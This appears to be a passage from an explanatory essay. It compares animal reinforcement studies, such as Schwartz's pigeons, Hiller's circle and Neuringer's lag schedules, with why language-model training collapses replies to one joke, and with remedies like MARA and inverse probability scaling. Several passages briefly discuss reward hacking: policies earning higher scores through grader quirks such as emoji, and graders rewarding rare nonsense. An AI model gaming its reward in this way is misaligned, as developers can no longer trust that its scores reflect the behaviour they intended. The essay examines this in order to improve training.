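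Kirk and colleagues' summaries are a better case, because the additional loss of variety followed training on human judgments of quality. West and Potts's poetry contests suggest what such judgments favor. People compared four-line poems by a base model and two post-trained ones on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Readers' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). A grader trained on these choices would probably favor pleasant poems and give little credit for originality. However, the contests included only five poems per model on each topic, too few to show how strong that effect would be.

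Vague traits also produce many replies of similar quality, which graders judge poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models agreed less with people when the replies were similarly good. Some of that drop in agreement is inevitable, since small differences in average ratings are mostly noise. But a reward model still gives one of two equally good jokes a higher score, and training then favors that joke.

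## Why reinforced animals repeat one response when many would pay

A model may settle on one joke because of its grader's small preferences. Experiments with animals can remove that cause by using a feeder that releases the same grain after every correct response, whatever form the response takes. Many animals still settle on one form.

### What shaping strengthens

B. F. Skinner's standard example of shaping is a pigeon learning to peck a spot on the wall. At first, the trainer gives it food for turning slightly toward the spot. Once the bird turns that way often, the trainer gives food only for a step toward the spot, later only for moving its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. If the trainer rewarded only a full peck from the start, the bird might never earn any food.

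Each step depends on variation in the bird's movements. Food makes a movement common, but the bird doesn't repeat it exactly. Some repetitions come closer to the target, and the trainer then gives food only for those.

In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues let pigeons peck anywhere in an area ten inches wide but gave them grain only for pecks in certain places. When the researchers moved those places back and forth, the pecks followed. Steps of half an inch to three inches all worked, and larger steps moved the pecks farther.

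Suppose a bird pecks mostly between the second and fourth inch, and the trainer starts rewarding only pecks beyond 3.5 inches. Those pecks become more common, a few land beyond the fourth inch, and the trainer can move the limit again. If the limit stays at 3.5 inches, a peck at 3.6 inches brings the same amount of grain as one at 9 inches, so the bird has no reason to go farther.

A criterion for warmth can get stuck in the same way. If a grader checks only whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, "I'm sorry to hear that" gets the same reward as a thoughtful answer. Tightening this criterion is much harder than moving a limit by an inch, because nobody can measure a small increase in warmth.

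Food also strengthens movements that aren't required for it, if they happen shortly before it arrives. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, measured how far back this effect reaches. They gave rats water for poking their noses into a particular hole, then calculated how often the rats repeated what they had done at various times before the water came. In the control rats, the water's effect halved with about every 1.8 seconds of delay. A poke into the wrong hole just before the right one would therefore also be reinforced to some extent, just as an emoji can be reinforced when it appears with a joke that scores well.

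The same experiment shows the kind of narrowing that a criterion requires, because only one of the wall's 20 holes gave water. According to the curve the researchers fitted, the control rats' pokes were at first about as varied as if they had used eight holes equally. After 120 rewards, that number had fallen to between two and three.

### One sequence out of seventy

Narrowing to one response is more puzzling when many responses earn food. Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave pigeons two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights. Each trial began with the light at the top left. A peck on one key moved it down one position, and a peck on the other moved it one to the right. Four pecks on each key, in any order, brought it to the bottom right and earned food, but a fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food.

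The order of the pecks didn't matter, so the number of sequences that earned food was

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

Each of the 12 pigeons developed one dominant sequence. In a later experiment, each bird's dominant sequence made up more than 80% of all its sequences (Schwartz, 1982, *Interval And Ratio Reinforcement Of A Complex Sequential Operant In Pigeons*). At that rate, two of a bird's trials picked at random would match at least 64% of the time, compared with 1.4% if it used all 70 sequences equally.

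The later experiment also suggests that the birds performed the sequence as a single unit. Schwartz varied the schedule on which sequences earned food. The schedule strongly affected how long the birds paused between sequences but had little effect on how long they took to complete one.

The pigeons could have gotten all the food without repeating themselves. A bird could have pecked either key at random until the light reached an edge of the grid, then pecked only the other key. This would have worked every time and could have produced any of the 70 sequences. But the bird would have had to watch the light and stop pecking one key at the right moment. If it ignored the light and chose each peck at random, it would get food on only about 27% of trials (70 in 256). Repeating a sequence that had worked was a simple way to avoid those failures.

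The sequences also differed in effort, though every correct one earned the same food. A bird that pecks one key four times and then the other key four times changes keys once, while a bird that alternates changes keys seven times. The average over all 70 sequences is four changes.

Language models narrowed their responses in a similar way on the graph-coloring problems of d'Aliberti and colleagues. Those problems, like the grid, offer many ways to fail. Under the winner-takes-all equation of Sinha and colleagues, a common response can displace an equally good one only when there are many ways to fail. Pigeons may not learn by anything like that equation, but it shows that rewarding every correct sequence equally could still produce a favorite.

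The criterion still influenced which sequences the birds used. When Schwartz required sequences to begin with two left pecks, or with a left and then a right, the pigeons learned to do this. They also remained able to produce other sequences, which became much more varied when the food stopped.

### Less food, more variation

Antonitis had found a similar effect of extinction in 1951 with rats that earned food by poking their noses through a long slot. The pokes clustered while they earned food and spread out when the food stopped.

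Some of these results have a simple explanation. If food has kept an animal's responses within certain limits, stopping the food removes those limits. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010), in *Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation*, give the example of rats rewarded for entering the odd-numbered arms of a maze. During extinction, the rats entered even-numbered arms more often, perhaps only because they no longer had a reason to prefer the odd ones.

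A better test measures a feature of the response that doesn't affect whether the animal gets food. In 2001, Gharib and colleagues measured how long rats held down a bar, since a press of any length could earn food. The durations became much more variable after the time when food was available had passed. In a 2004 study, signals indicated how likely food was on each trial, and durations varied more when the chance was 25% than when food was certain. The two kinds of trial were randomly mixed, so tiredness or overall hunger couldn't explain the difference.

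Stahlman and colleagues extended this to six pigeons, which pecked a colored circle on a touchscreen. The color indicated the chance of food at the end of the trial, from 100% down to 0.6%. Each bird pecked between 31,000 and 121,000 times over the experiment, with an average of about 80,000.

The sideways spread of the pecks was about the same when the chance of food was 100%, 35.3% or 12.5%. It was clearly wider at 4.4% and somewhat wider still at 0.6%. The time between pecks also became more variable as food became less likely. The share of pecks that hit the circle didn't change systematically, so the wider spread probably didn't come from less careful aim.

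Some features of the pecks didn't follow the rule. Unlike the rats' bar presses, the pecks didn't vary more in duration when food was unlikely. Their vertical spread was greatest when food was certain, probably because the birds began pecking downward toward the food cup. The threshold also differed, since a 25% chance of food affected the rats but a 12.5% chance didn't noticeably widen the spread of the pigeons' pecks.

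The size of the reward also matters. In *The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay*, Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011) combined two chances of food, 12.5% and 4.4%, with two amounts, 2.8 and 25.2 seconds of access to grain. Variation increased only when the lower chance was combined with the smaller amount. The horizontal spread of responses was then about 39% greater than the average of the other three combinations. In a second experiment, delaying the food by four seconds also made behavior more variable.

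An animal looking for food may lose its current reward by trying something new. When that reward is small or unlikely, the animal has less to lose and more to gain from finding another source. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) adds that behavior usually becomes more repetitive as a possible reward gets closer.

During extinction, when a pigeon's usual response is no longer rewarded, the pigeon begins to try other responses. A policy trained with GRPO doesn't react this way. If it told only jokes about coffee and a developer scored them all zero, the tied scores would provide no training signal.

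### People who had to find the rule

*Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (Schwartz, 1982) reports seven experiments that repeated the task with 115 undergraduates. They too earned rewards by pressing two keys four times each in any order. They settled on fixed sequences, then varied them more when the rewards stopped.

But when Schwartz told the students to find the rule that determined which sequences earned a reward, they didn't develop fixed sequences. So whether people repeated themselves depended on what they were trying to do, not only on the chance to earn rewards.

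Students who had first earned rewards for successful sequences were worse at discovering rules later. Suppose the hidden rule is that a sequence must begin with two left presses, which 15 of the 70 possible sequences do. Someone who always presses left four times and then right four times will succeed, but won't know whether the rule concerns the first two presses, the last press or the number of changes between keys. To find out, they have to try sequences that might fail. Past rewards for repeating a sequence that worked could make that harder.

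Four more experiments in *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior* (Schwartz, 1988) found that such a history could interfere even with substantially different later tasks.

*Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery* (Steele, Hayes and Brownstein, 1990) did not find this interference in college students. One group had first earned rewards for pressing keys in a particular sequence, another had received rewards that didn't depend on what they pressed, and a third had no earlier training. All three groups solved the same number of problems and needed the same number of trials.

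The two groups with earlier training were also equally repetitive during that training. Steele and colleagues suggest that doing the task many times is enough to make people repetitive. That is plausible, since repeating an easy sequence saves effort and thought whether or not it is rewarded. But rewards that didn't depend on what students did still came after some sequence, and students may have taken them as a sign that the sequence was working. Training a group without rewards would help separate the effect of practice from that of accidental reward.

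The evidence that people fall into fixed sequences is stronger than the evidence that rewards cause this or make people worse at finding rules.

### Food that comes regardless of behavior

In 1948, Skinner studied accidental reward by giving hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Nearly every bird still developed a recognizable habit. Skinner called this behavior superstitious because the birds acted as though it produced the food.

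*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) quotes Skinner's explanation, which begins with a coincidence: "The bird happens to be executing some response as the hopper appears". The food makes that response more frequent, so the bird is more likely to be doing it when the next food arrives, which strengthens the response further. A small accidental lead could grow into a habit this way, much as a joke that a policy already tells often can displace an equally good one.

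Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment with closer observation. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer recorded what each bird did, second by second, using 16 categories such as turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings and pecking the floor.

Soon after eating, the birds did various things that differed from bird to bird, such as turning or flapping. The researchers called these interim activities. Later in the interval, each bird switched to a terminal response and usually continued it until food arrived. On the 12-second schedule, the terminal response began 6 to 8 seconds after the previous food.

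Skinner's account has trouble with both classes. The interim activities rarely happened close to the next food delivery, so accidental reward can't easily explain them. The terminal response did happen just before food, but on the 12-second schedule all four birds developed the same one, pecking at the wall that held the feeder. If accidental reward had produced it, the birds would probably have developed different responses.

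Pigeons peck when they eat, so Staddon and Simmelhag compare the terminal response, pecking, to Pavlov's conditioning, in which an animal begins to respond to food before it arrives. In their experiment, making the food depend on pecking a key barely changed the pattern of interim and terminal behavior.

The pigeons did differ in where they pecked on the wall, and one developed a rapid sideways head shake on the 12-second schedule. Accidental reward may have influenced such details even if it didn't select pecking itself.

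Timberlake and Lucas (1985) report that later experiments supported both views. In some experiments, animals that had earned rewards for a response kept making it after the rewards stopped depending on it. Staddon and Simmelhag also acknowledged that Pavlovian conditioning couldn't explain every case.

Hungry pigeons can peck repetitively even when no explicit reward follows. Palya and Zacny (1980), in *Stereotyped adjunctive pecking by caged pigeons*, observed 77 underfed birds in their home cages for up to 285 days. Forty-nine of them pecked repeatedly at particular spots on at least a quarter of the days, and several pecked more than 50,000 times a day. This is closer to the pacing of a caged carnivore than to response stereotypy. Repeated pecking alone is therefore poor evidence that a reward caused it.

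### When trained behavior drifts toward instinct

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and advertising, described in 1961 how animals could stop performing behavior they had learned well. They taught a raccoon to put coins in a container for food, but it began to rub the coins together instead of letting go. Pigs that had learned to carry wooden coins to a bank began to drop them and root at them. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the new behavior resembled what each species naturally does with food.

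Staddon and Simmelhag point out that reinforcement for the trained act can't explain the drift, because the drift delayed the food. The same is true of pigeons' behavior in other experiments they describe. If a key lights up for a few seconds before each delivery of food, pigeons begin to peck it, usually within a hundred pairings, even though they don't need to peck to get the food. They keep pecking even when a peck turns off the light and cancels the food.

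In both instinctive drift and reward hacking, the trainer gets something other than the intended behavior. But a policy that hacks its reward gets a higher score, whereas the raccoon got less food. The raccoon's behavior is closer to a habit that a language model keeps from earlier training even though the reward discourages it. It is therefore not a model for the goblin habit, if the Nerdy reward really did favor goblins.

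Animals do some things more readily than others before any reward is given. The Brelands' animals and Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons both suggest that these tendencies can affect which behavior becomes dominant more than the trainer's criterion does. A base model also has strong tendencies before any grader scores its replies, although they come from text rather than evolution.

### Pigeons that kept their pecks spread out

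If behavior narrows partly because animals start out favoring some responses and because some responses take less effort, it should narrow less when an experimenter removes those differences. George Hiller came close to testing this in his 1987 thesis, *Stereotypy of a Spatial Operant in Pigeons and the Law of Effect*. He let pigeons peck at any of 72 positions around a circle, all of which required equal effort.

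When every peck earned food, the birds spread their pecks around the entire circle instead of settling on a favorite position. They did the same when a random 20% of pecks earned food. This second result is a problem for Skinner's account of superstition because, by chance, pecks at some positions must have earned food more often early on. Under his account, the birds should then have pecked more at those positions, earned more food there and gradually settled on them.

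The birds could tell the positions apart. Hiller shaped their pecks toward 12 targets spaced evenly around the circle, and no target was harder to teach than another. So the pigeons could have concentrated on one position, but they didn't when they had no reason to.

Their behavior wasn't random, however. A bird could use all 72 positions equally and still be predictable, for example by always moving one position clockwise. After a rewarded peck, the birds tended to move a small and consistent distance to the next position, whereas after an unrewarded peck they moved farther and less predictably. Hiller found that these movements didn't become more fixed with training.

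Schwartz's and Hiller's tasks offered almost the same number of responses that earned food, but they differed in other ways:

| | Schwartz's grid | Hiller's circle, every peck rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that earn food | 70 sequences of eight pecks | 72 positions for a single peck |
| Chance that random pecking succeeds | 27% | 100% |
| Effort | one to seven changes of key | equal |
| Result | one dominant sequence per bird | pecks spread around the circle |

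Any of these differences could explain the results. The risk of failure gives a bird a reason to repeat what has worked, and unequal effort gives it a reason to prefer an easy sequence. Also, unlike one peck on a circle, eight pecks in a row can become a single practiced unit.

The 20% condition suggests that failure alone isn't enough to make birds repeat one response. Four out of five pecks went unrewarded, yet the birds didn't settle on one position. The failures didn't depend on where the bird pecked, so repeating a successful position didn't help it avoid them. In Schwartz's grid, repeating a successful sequence always helped the bird avoid failure.

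The winner-takes-all equation also predicts that a policy's responses won't narrow when they all earn the same reward, and that their probabilities won't change on average when rewards are random but equally likely for every response. A real policy that learned from a limited number of rollouts could still drift toward a response that happened to be rewarded more often, though Hiller's pigeons apparently didn't.

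Two further experiments would help separate the causes. The first would reward any eight pecks on Schwartz's two keys, which removes the risk of failure but leaves some sequences easier than others. If effort matters, a bird would probably peck the same key eight times. The second would use Hiller's circle but never reward pecks at half the positions. Failure would then depend on the bird's choice, while effort stayed equal. If the pecks spread over all the rewarded positions, avoiding failure wouldn't be enough to produce a favorite position.

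The slot that Antonitis used may fit the same pattern. Rats could poke anywhere along it, but a slot has a middle and two ends, and some points were probably easier to reach than others. The pokes could have clustered at those easier points, which a circle where every point takes equal effort doesn't have.

Language models are rarely in the same position as Hiller's pigeons. Changing replies doesn't take effort for a model the way changing keys does for a pigeon, but some replies start out far more probable than others. The grader also gives some replies lower scores, so some replies count as failures. Both conditions favor a dominant reply, even before a reward model adds higher scores for replies with an emoji or a goblin.

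Once an animal favors one response, it can keep repeating it even when repetition reduces its rewards. In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, Schwartz (1982) found that pigeons kept using only a few sequences even though they got food only when a sequence differed from the previous one. They missed at least half the food they could have earned.

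## Rewarding variation in animals and in models

Schwartz concluded from this failure that reinforcement can't produce variation. The task seemed easy, because a pigeon could have earned all the food by alternating between two sequences. But even after Schwartz trained the same birds to alternate between two particular sequences, none earned more than half the food when he tested them again. He suggested that food gives an animal both information about what worked and pleasure, and that the pleasure makes the animal repeat a response even when repeating it earns less food.

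Two earlier studies, one with dolphins and one with children, had suggested the opposite.

### New tricks and new buildings

In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park in Hawaii showed audiences how they taught a dolphin something new. They blew a whistle the moment she made a movement they wanted, then fed her. Pryor and Chase recount in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (2014) that the trainers chose a new behavior for each of four daily shows, until a dolphin named Malia began to come up with her own. She rolled onto her back, lifted her tail into the air and coasted across the tank.

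Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) tried to reproduce this with Hou, a young dolphin without experimental training, in a report titled *The Creative Porpoise*. Their rule, which Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote, was that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable". Hou was slow to learn it. In one early session she made the same looping leap 25 times in twelve and a half minutes without a reward. Then she stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool, which was new, so the trainers rewarded it. In the 16th session she suddenly produced four new movements, one of them 44 times. After 33 sessions her behavior was so complex that the trainers struggled to tell her movements apart, and they ended the training.

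It's hard to say what caused the change. The trainers sometimes had to reward old movements to keep Hou responding. They also stopped rewarding movements they had rewarded before, a procedure called extinction, which by itself makes behavior more varied. In *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, Holth (2012) disputes the common view that the study showed novelty itself being reinforced.

Goetz and Baer (1973) made a clearer comparison. When they praised preschool children the first time a child built a particular form with blocks in each session, the children built more and more different forms, including some they had never built before. When they praised repetition instead, the children built the same form over and over. The rule for praise therefore affected how much the children varied their forms, but the children may simply have inferred what the adults wanted and done it.

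*Generalization Characteristics of Form Diversity and Novel Form Production Among Preschool Children* describes a similar experiment with four children. The study covered blocks, Lego, drawing and painting, and the children's increased variety carried over from one material to others. However, the adults also showed the children new forms, so praise may not be the only cause of the increase.

### Why Schwartz's pigeons failed

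Page and Neuringer (1985) suspected that the problem was Schwartz's limit of four pecks per key. When they simulated random pecking under his rules on a computer, only 29% of trials earned food, so a bird that varied freely would have gone unrewarded on most trials.

Page and Neuringer then let pigeons peck the two keys eight times in any combination, which allows 2⁸ = 256 sequences. The birds earned food on more than 90% of trials. With Schwartz's limit back in place, they did as badly as his birds had.

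The limit explains why Schwartz's birds missed so much food, but removing it didn't make behavior more varied. Nergaard and Holth point out that in one of Page and Neuringer's comparisons, the birds produced nearly the same percentage of different sequences with and without the limit. In another, which followed Schwartz's procedure more closely, they varied more with the limit.

Page and Neuringer produced more varied behavior with a stricter requirement, a lag schedule, which reinforces a sequence only if it differs from a set number of recent ones. As they raised the lag from 5 to 50, the percentage of different sequences rose until the lag reached 25, then fell slightly. A bird can meet a lag of 1 by alternating two sequences. To meet a lag of 50 with a fixed routine, it would have to remember 51 sequences in order, whereas random pecking would succeed on about 82% of trials.

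Giving food on only some trials can also make behavior vary, so these experiments needed a yoked control, in which the birds got food on the same trials as in an earlier session under the lag schedule, whatever they pecked. The birds became fairly repetitive under the control, so intermittent food can't have caused most of the variation.

Frequency-dependent schedules reward whatever an animal has done least often. In 1966, Blough sorted the times between a pigeon's pecks into ranges and rewarded the bird when a new time fell in the range with the fewest entries. The times became highly varied. Machado tried a more lenient version with single pecks on two keys. The more often a bird pecked right, the less likely a right peck was to be rewarded. His pigeons simply alternated between left and right.

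### What a short pause does

Many of these experiments also forced the animal to pause after each peck. Morris tested the effect of this pause by feeding pigeons for four-peck sequences that differed from the previous two. Fewer than 32% of sequences qualified when the birds could peck freely, compared with about 75% when the lights went out for two seconds after every peck. Random pecking would have qualified about 88% of the time, so even with the pause, the birds repeated themselves more often than they would have by chance.

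Neuringer found a similar effect in rats pressing levers. A one-second pause between presses raised variation greatly, and longer pauses, up to 20 seconds, raised it only slightly more.

This is unusual, because a pause puts the early responses further from the food, which normally makes them harder to reinforce. Animals also normally learn a short fixed sequence more easily than a long one, but Page and Neuringer's pigeons met the requirement to vary more often with eight pecks than with four. Random pecking would produce the same result. For example, it would meet a lag of 5 on 72% of trials with four pecks and 98% with eight.

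### Is variation itself reinforced?

Neuringer thinks variation is a dimension of behavior that reinforcement can raise or lower, like the speed or force of a response. He proposes that animals have an inborn source of randomness. A pause would help them behave randomly by making the last few pecks harder to remember, since memory interferes with random behavior. Alcohol disrupts learned repetition but hardly affects behavior that is already varied, which fits this account. Delaying the food also disrupted repeated sequences but usually not varied ones.

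Animals can also vary on cue. Page and Neuringer trained pigeons to vary their sequences when the keys were red and to repeat a sequence in the other part of the task (described in Souza and Abreu-Rodrigues, 2010). Dolphins can learn to innovate on cue. Several animals that Yeater et al. (2024) tested invented new behaviors, though some varied much more than others.

In *Choosing to Vary and Repeat*, pigeons could earn food either for a sequence of pecks unlike their last three or for one that matched any of them. How often they varied depended on how often variation earned food compared with repetition. Pigeons divide their pecks between two keys in much the same way, based on how often each one produces food.

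Machado and Barba argue that variation can arise without itself being reinforced. Suppose a pigeon has just earned food by pecking left, left, right, right. Under a lag schedule, that sequence won't earn food again for a while, so it weakens. Sequences the bird hasn't used lately are more likely to earn food, so they strengthen, and no sequence stays dominant for long. Nergaard and Holth describe a similar cycle in which food makes the bird repeat a behavior, the repetition stops earning food, extinction makes the bird's behavior vary, and a different behavior earns food.

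Some of the evidence for this view comes from Neuringer's own experiments. His rats tended to start a new sequence on the lever where the last one had ended if they had just earned food, and to switch levers if they had failed. In another experiment, only every fourth qualifying sequence earned food, and the first two sequences were more varied than the last two. If food reinforced variation directly, variation should have increased as the food got closer, as other reinforced features of behavior do.

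Pigeons can also vary their sequences when the reward doesn't require it. In one experiment, they got food for any eight pecks that included a certain number of switches between keys. They could have repeated one sequence but produced many different ones. They varied even more when each sequence had to differ from the last 25, though much of the variety may have come just from learning how often to switch, the kind of explanation Machado had suggested.

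Nergaard and Holth also object to the yoked control. A bird in that condition can keep earning food from one favorite sequence, so no sequence undergoes steady extinction. The control therefore can't rule out extinction as the cause of variation under a lag schedule. This is a good objection, but extinction doesn't easily explain sessions in which pigeons met a lag of 5 on every trial, because there were no failures to make their behavior more varied. Nergaard and Holth reply that extinction may have produced the variation earlier, or that the birds had learned an efficient routine. Pigeons in another experiment did learn such routines at lags of 1 and 5, although their sequences had only four pecks.

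The usual statistic can't detect a routine. It measures how evenly an animal uses the available sequences, so a bird that went through all 16 four-peck sequences in the same order every time would get the highest possible score. Nergaard and Holth recommend studying clearly different actions instead of strings of pecks, which would make it easier to see whether an animal repeats one action until that action is no longer rewarded. Both sides agree that requiring variation produces more of it.

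### Dividing the reward by the probability

Most training of language models has no such requirement. It is closer to the yoked control, in that a familiar joke can keep paying. Sinha and colleagues, who showed how a common reply can displace an equally good one, propose a correction called inverse probability scaling:

scaled reward = r(o) / p(o)

Here o is an outcome, such as a particular joke in any wording, and p(o) is how often the policy produces it. Suppose a policy tells one joke 90% of the time and an equally good joke 10% of the time, and each earns a reward of 1. Dividing by p(o) raises the reward per telling to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for the common joke and 1/0.1 = 10 for the rare one. Over 100 replies, each joke then earns a total of 100, whereas the original rewards would total 90 and 10.

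For the simplified policy that Sinha and colleagues analyze, training changes the adjustable number for outcome i at the rate

r(i) − p(i) · Σ r(k)

With the two jokes, this is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 for the common one and 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.8 for the rare one. Both values become zero when each joke makes up half the replies. If the rewards are unequal, the jokes' shares become proportional to them, so jokes that earn 3 and 1 end up as 75% and 25% of the replies.

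A frequency-dependent schedule works in much the same way, since it rewards a response less as that response becomes more common. Machado's pigeons got food less often for a common response, while the policy gets a smaller reward each time. The training program estimates p(o) by counting outcomes within a group of rollouts. If ten rollouts contain the common joke nine times and the rare one once, and all ten get the same score, ordinary GRPO has nothing to learn from. Scaling the rewards makes GRPO raise the rare joke's probability and lower the common one's.

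Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with a known, finite list of valid answers. The table shows the share of those answers that the trained models found:

| Problem | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Group size matters because a few rollouts give only a crude estimate of how common an answer is. The 43.9% result came from groups of 16 rollouts. With groups of four, the model found 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than with ordinary GRPO.

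The method also found more molecules in a drug-design test, but one of the baselines looks weak. That baseline, the standard method, couldn't find 100 good molecules in 5,000 attempts. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the standard method needed only about 1,400 attempts on a task with the same name and threshold.

### Extra reward for good but unlikely replies

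The same paper proposes Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward only for replies that score at least a threshold τ. From these good replies, it picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every other good reply y then gets the reward

R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty cancels π_ref(y):

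π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(z)/β) · π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β)

The result doesn't depend on y, so all good replies should end up equally likely. Suppose the reference model tells one good joke 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and β is 0.1. The rare joke gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, which exactly offsets its lower starting probability.

Unlike a frequency-dependent schedule, MARA pays no attention to what the policy has been doing lately. It rewards replies that were unlikely before training.

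GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a very small problem, training a model to answer with a random 1 or 2 and giving full reward for either number. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often.

### Practicing stored successes

d'Aliberti and colleagues keep rare solutions by storing them. The first time a model finds a new kind of correct solution to a training problem, their program saves that example. It then trains the model to imitate all the saved solutions for the problem, giving each the same weight however often the model originally found it. They call the combination of this replay with a reinforcement learning method named MaxRL "Re:Max".

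In tests of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on five types of problem, Re:Max raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO, and gave 1.9 times as many effective kinds of solution. On graph coloring, equal weighting recovered about 0.6 more solutions per problem than replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model found them, so the benefit didn't come only from storing solutions.

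Replay is more like making an animal practice every trick it has learned than like rewarding it for variation. With replay, a solution can stay in use without turning up in new rollouts, but only if the model has already found it.

### Results without an answer key

These experiments mostly used problems where a program can tell whether an answer is right and whether two answers are the same. The closest test to humor is GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with creative questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts with one reward model and evaluated it with another. RLOO is an ordinary training method similar to GRPO, and the researchers added MARA to a method of this kind:

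| Model | Score from the second reward model | Variety in meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL penalty with the two models swapped | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the score, but it didn't restore the variety in meaning that ordinary training removed. The second version of MARA produced the most distinct kinds of answer on average, but each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so the improvement over the original model could be partly chance. People didn't rate the answers.

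MARA may work less well here because its bonus depends on the probability of the exact text. A familiar idea in unusual words can receive as large a bonus as a new idea. Longer replies are usually less probable, so the bonus could also favor length.

Inverse probability scaling has a similar problem with open-ended text. If 16 jokes all differ in wording and the program counts each as a separate outcome, it multiplies every reward by the same number. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the change. To have any effect, the method needs a judge that can tell when two replies are the same joke. Replay also needs such a judge. D'Aliberti and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

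In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) add a measure of deviation to DPO and a related method to make stories more varied in meaning and style without making them worse. Their approach uses preference pairs, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers.

### Being different without being funny

A reward for difference can produce behavior that has little to do with what the trainer wanted. Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland (1997) gave budgerigars food when a call differed enough from their recent calls, up to the last three. Most of the birds modified and combined calls they already knew. Pryor and Chase report that one bird met the requirement by pecking the wall of the chamber.

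The remedies for models are meant to avoid this by giving extra credit only to replies that a grader accepts. They therefore depend on the grader, and its mistakes can do more harm. Nonsense that the grader accepts as humor is often very improbable, so it can get a large bonus for being rare. This would have been a serious danger with Larson's test of surprise, which accepted replies with shuffled words about as often as witty ones. Replay could prolong the problem by repeatedly training the model on a bad joke that once scored well.

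Inverse probability scaling can also produce mostly low-scoring replies if there are many more of them than good ones. Suppose ten good jokes earn 1 each and 1,000 dull ones earn 0.1 each. If each joke's share of the replies is proportional to its reward, the dull jokes make up 91% of the replies. The shares also depend on where the scores' zero point is, which is arbitrary in a Bradley-Terry reward model. Two jokes with scores of 1 and 3 would get shares of 25% and 75%, but adding 10 to both scores would change the shares to 46% and 54%.

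More variety among jokes also wouldn't remove an emoji that follows every joke. Developers could instead treat "emoji" and "no emoji" as the two outcomes. If plain jokes earn 1 and the emoji adds 0.41, scaling would put the emoji after 59% of jokes, compared with 98% in the earlier example with a KL penalty. But developers would have to know about the emoji in advance, and OpenAI didn't look for goblins until people had noticed them.

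MARA could help even if nobody has identified the marker. Once two jokes pass the threshold, their original scores no longer matter, so the emoji's extra 0.41 gives no further advantage. But the bonus could still lift a dull joke over the threshold. In the creative test, the threshold was a high percentile of each batch's scores, so a small bonus could easily decide which replies passed.

### How far the animals are a guide

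No experiment seems to have applied the same reward schedule to animals and language models, so the comparison is only an analogy. It supports the general idea that rewarding every success equally can leave behavior narrow, while giving unusual successes a larger reward can widen it. Schwartz's task also suggests that a reward for being different may have little effect if most attempts at variation fail for some other reason.

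Variation probably has different causes in animals and in models. Hunger and extinction can make a pigeon try something new, but neither has a close equivalent in GRPO. Neuringer had to infer a source of randomness in animals, whereas a chatbot's software normally has one built in. The software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so training only has to keep those probabilities spread out.

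Pigeons and models both start with tendencies, and a model's come from text. A lag schedule compares only the responses made during the experiment, whereas MARA's bonus depends directly on the model's initial tendencies.

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes coffee jokes more varied can also change its answers about spreadsheets. Animals carry habits to new settings too. Malia and Hou kept inventing behaviors after their experiments ended, and Malia once slid across six feet of wet pavement to tap a trainer on the ankle. But developers can't predict from this how far a change in a model will spread.

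The pigeons also kept learning with every trial, while a released chatbot's weights normally stay fixed. In a new conversation, the chatbot usually has no record of which joke it gave the previous user, so it can't alternate between two jokes the way Machado's pigeons alternated between keys. If training has left one coffee joke with a probability of 99%, nearly everyone who asks for one will get that joke.
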